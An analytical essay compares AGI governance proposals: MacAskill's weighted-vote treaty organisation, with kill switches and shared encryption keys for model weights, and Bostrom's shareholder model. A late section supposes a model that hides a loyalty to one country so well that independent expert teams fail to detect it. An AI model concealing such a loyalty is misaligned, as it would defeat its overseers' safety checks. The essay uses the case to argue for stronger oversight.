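The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, a limit it could change. Non-members would be "in good standing" if they respected the same limit and did not attack members. They would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

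Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would need a double majority, with two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include what principles the AI should follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model).

### Who could pass or block a decision

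The percentages show which groups of countries could win a vote. The calculations below, which are not MacAskill's, assume that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of 1.875%.

| Countries in favour | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
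| The same six, plus other countries with 5.3% | 66.7% | 6 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except four of the smaller founders | 92.5% | 5 of 9 | Passes | Fails |

On ordinary decisions, the United States would win every vote, even if all other members opposed it. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks the United States would not join otherwise, and because it would make decisions faster. But the other members could never form a majority without the United States, so they would lack one of the usual reasons for accepting defeat, the chance to win next time.

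On major decisions, any four of the other founders could block a proposal, even with only 7.5% of the votes between them. The four chip suppliers could do this, and so could the four smaller members of the Five Eyes. Countries that were not founders would have much less power. Even if they all voted together, their 33% of the votes could not stop a proposal that all nine founders supported, because the founders' 67% is just above the required two-thirds.

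The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold, and it does not include starting or pausing a training run. Members would have to adopt a "responsible scaling policy" by a supermajority. That policy could set safety conditions for further training, but the United States could set the pace alone within it. The list does include deployment, but a model can do valuable research for its owners before they offer it to others. If "deployment" does not cover that use, the other founders could have no say over it.

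### Shares without votes

Companies could buy part of the 23% on sale but could not vote. The plan's draft treaty does not specify whether their shares would still count towards the total. If companies bought all 23% and those shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. This calculation is also not MacAskill's. The only remaining check on the United States would be the requirement that six founders agree.

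That condition appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If governments signed the draft as written and the non-voting shares did not count, the United States could decide everything alone, including whether to amend the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight, but it would remove the main limit on American power.

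The United States would reach two-thirds only if at least 22% of the equity carried no votes. Companies might never buy that much. But the organisation would sell the 23% in stages, so the United States could still reach two-thirds at the start if unsold shares did not count. The 10% reserved for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. In that case, the United States would reach two-thirds if another 12% were held by companies or still unsold.

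Keeping non-voting shares in the total would solve this problem, but each would then act like a vote against every proposal. If 23% of the equity were non-voting, a major decision would need about 87% of the votes that members could cast. A better solution would be to write the founders' condition into the treaty and cap the American share of the votes below two-thirds. The 1973 Intelsat agreements set a much lower cap.

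### Keys and kill switches

A country that lost a vote might ignore the result, especially if the AI ran on its territory. Half of the organisation's computing power would be in the United States, so MacAskill wants physical safeguards that would make it hard for the American government to take over the project.

One option is to encrypt the model's weights, if this is technically feasible, and divide them among the founders so that six of the nine must cooperate to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. As a simpler example, suppose the key is 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The method uses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and each holder gets one point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but a line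 through only one point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six holders, the method replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also use a form of arithmetic in which having too few points gives no information about the key.

This protects stored files, but the organisation would have to decrypt the weights to run the model. A government that controlled the building could try to copy them then. The second safeguard is to give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches in the data centres.

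MacAskill does not specify how many leaders would have to act together. If one were enough, any founder, such as New Zealand, could shut down a project that the other eight had voted to continue. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send them signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed four messages, six countries would have to stop sending theirs to cause a shutdown.

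These switches would make a vote partly enforceable, which the votes of Facebook's users never were. But the switches could only stop the AI, not make a government use it as the members had decided. They would also do little if the host had already copied the weights to a secret data centre, or could disconnect the switches before anyone used them. And once hospitals and power grids depended on the AI, a founder might hesitate to turn it off.

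MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to accept the switches. He mentions an alternative in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. This would be easier for the United States to accept, but if the other founders together owned only a small share of the chips, the United States could absorb the loss of that share.

### Bostrom's shareholders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a different way to share control. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The country where a company was based, probably the United States, would regulate it but promise not to seize it.

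Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B ten and class C 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, while the other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. If 99% of a company's shares were class A and 1% were class C, the class C holders would have 91% of the votes. Wide ownership of profits would therefore not guarantee wide control, although Bostrom wants both. He also suggests that each country might be limited to around 20% of the shares.

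Bostrom argues that his model would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, because company law and stock markets already exist. Private investors could pay for it. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would also own shares, giving them a reason to oppose a government takeover. But he accepts that states might see a joint public organisation as more legitimate, and that most of the company's taxes would go to its home country.

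Bostrom also claims that his model would be fairer than a project run by the United States alone, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. A purely American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal influence. He estimates a lower coefficient, between 0.90 and 0.92, for global share ownership.

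The share of control held by the most influential 1% of humanity gives the opposite result. If all Americans had equal influence over a national project, that share would be about 24%. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and that share ownership is probably more concentrated still. If votes in his model followed that pattern, the richest 1% would have about half of the control or more. His model would include more people, but many would have almost no influence, and a person with no savings would have none unless a government, charity or pension fund bought shares for them.

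Gini coefficients can also make the treaty organisation look fairer than it is. If all 33% of the equity outside the founders carried votes, and each country's votes were divided equally among its people, the organisation's voting shares would have a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.6, much more equal than either of Bostrom's figures. But the American share would be 52%, enough to decide every ordinary decision, so the other 48% of the votes would have no effect.

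Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues against leaving the first AGI to a private company. Company boards were not designed to control political power, and a chief executive with an AGI might persuade, deceive or ignore the board. This objection applies to Bostrom's model even if millions of people own shares, though he would rely on government regulation as a second check.

### Whom the votes represent

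The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or roughly 9% of humanity. MacAskill calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one nation.

According to Forethought, if each person had one vote, a government might be able to gain votes by using AGI to raise children on a huge scale or create digital citizens. If each country had one vote, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. Forethought therefore prefers fixed, weighted votes. But a country would then keep its share even if its population shrank or its government became authoritarian. An American would also start with about four times as much voting weight as the average citizen of the other founding countries, and nothing would automatically correct this.

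Forethought gives another reason for limiting membership to democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The difference is a reason to be careful about giving votes to authoritarian governments, but a weak reason for excluding their citizens, many of whom disagree with those governments. It also does not explain why democracies such as India and Brazil should not be founders.

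Forethought adds that the largest gain comes from replacing one ruler with a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people, since including all eight billion would multiply the number represented by only about ten. This may be right about the variety of moral views that influence decisions. But a wider range of views among the founders does not give the people left out a reason to accept rules they had no part in making.

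Even people in the founding countries would not vote on AGI themselves. Their governments would appoint representatives, probably without consulting voters on particular decisions. The American representative would cast 52% of the votes as a single block, even if Americans were almost evenly divided. About 77 million people, less than 1% of humanity, voted for the current president, whose government could decide every ordinary question. Legislatures could give voters more say by requiring their own approval before a representative voted on a major decision, though that would take time.

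Countries outside the organisation would depend on the goodwill of those inside it. Members would decide whether an outsider was in good standing, and no court would hear an appeal. They would also decide whether to enforce the treaty's promises. Both are major decisions, which the United States could veto, so it could block any action against itself if it broke its promise to respect another country's sovereignty.

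### When the AI exceeds its overseers

A reason to concentrate AGI development in one organisation is that, without close competitors, it could pause for several months to deal with a safety problem. MacAskill thinks this could be extremely valuable. But Forethought warns that if the organisation's AI rapidly became far more capable than any other, whoever controlled the organisation could become a de facto world government. Voting rules written for a technology project would then determine who governed the world.

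Intelsat's founders could renegotiate because controlling the early satellites did not give the United States power over every other country. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But by then the United States might have little reason to give up its majority. It could veto amendments, and the draft includes no default arrangement if the talks fail. The other founders would have more bargaining power before AGI, while the project still needed their chips and researchers, so they would do better to agree on the later shares at the start.

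Even if no country abused its power, another problem would remain. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that political checks rely on overseers understanding those in power well enough to judge them. A legislature may not follow all of a central bank's reasoning, but it can compare inflation with the bank's target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work.

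Rost considers what would happen if a superintelligent AI held a limited role in government. Citizens might not be able to understand its reasons, officials might not be able to evaluate its performance, and people might not be able to contest its decisions effectively. These checks normally work separately, but they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the AI for themselves, so they would weaken together if the AI were far more capable than its overseers.

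In MacAskill's plan, states would govern the AI rather than the reverse, so Rost's argument does not apply to it directly. But they would still have to judge whether the AI was safe. Suppose a model has a hidden loyalty to one country, and each of the nine founders has a team of experts looking for it independently. If each team has a 50% chance of finding it, there is about a 75% chance that at least four will, which is enough for their governments to block deployment. If a more capable model hides the loyalty so well that each team has only a 10% chance, the chance of at least four finding it falls below 1%.

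If the teams shared evidence and one team's discovery could convince the others, the chance of catching the problem would rise to 61%, even with the more capable model. This assumes, as Condorcet's jury theorem does, that the teams' errors are independent, which they would not be if all nine took advice from the AI they were judging. The founders would need to keep the teams and their tools separate, which is difficult when one organisation holds the best models and employs many of the best researchers.

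Rost distinguishes between reasoning that is hidden and reasoning that people could never follow. Better tools for examining AI models might solve the first problem. Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet to the second, though several AI systems checking one another might reduce some of the risks. While the members of an AGI organisation could still judge the AI's work, they could limit their exposure by voting to keep the AI out of decisions whose results they would be unable to check. That limit would reduce the profits of the AI's owners and slow their research, and the United States could veto it.
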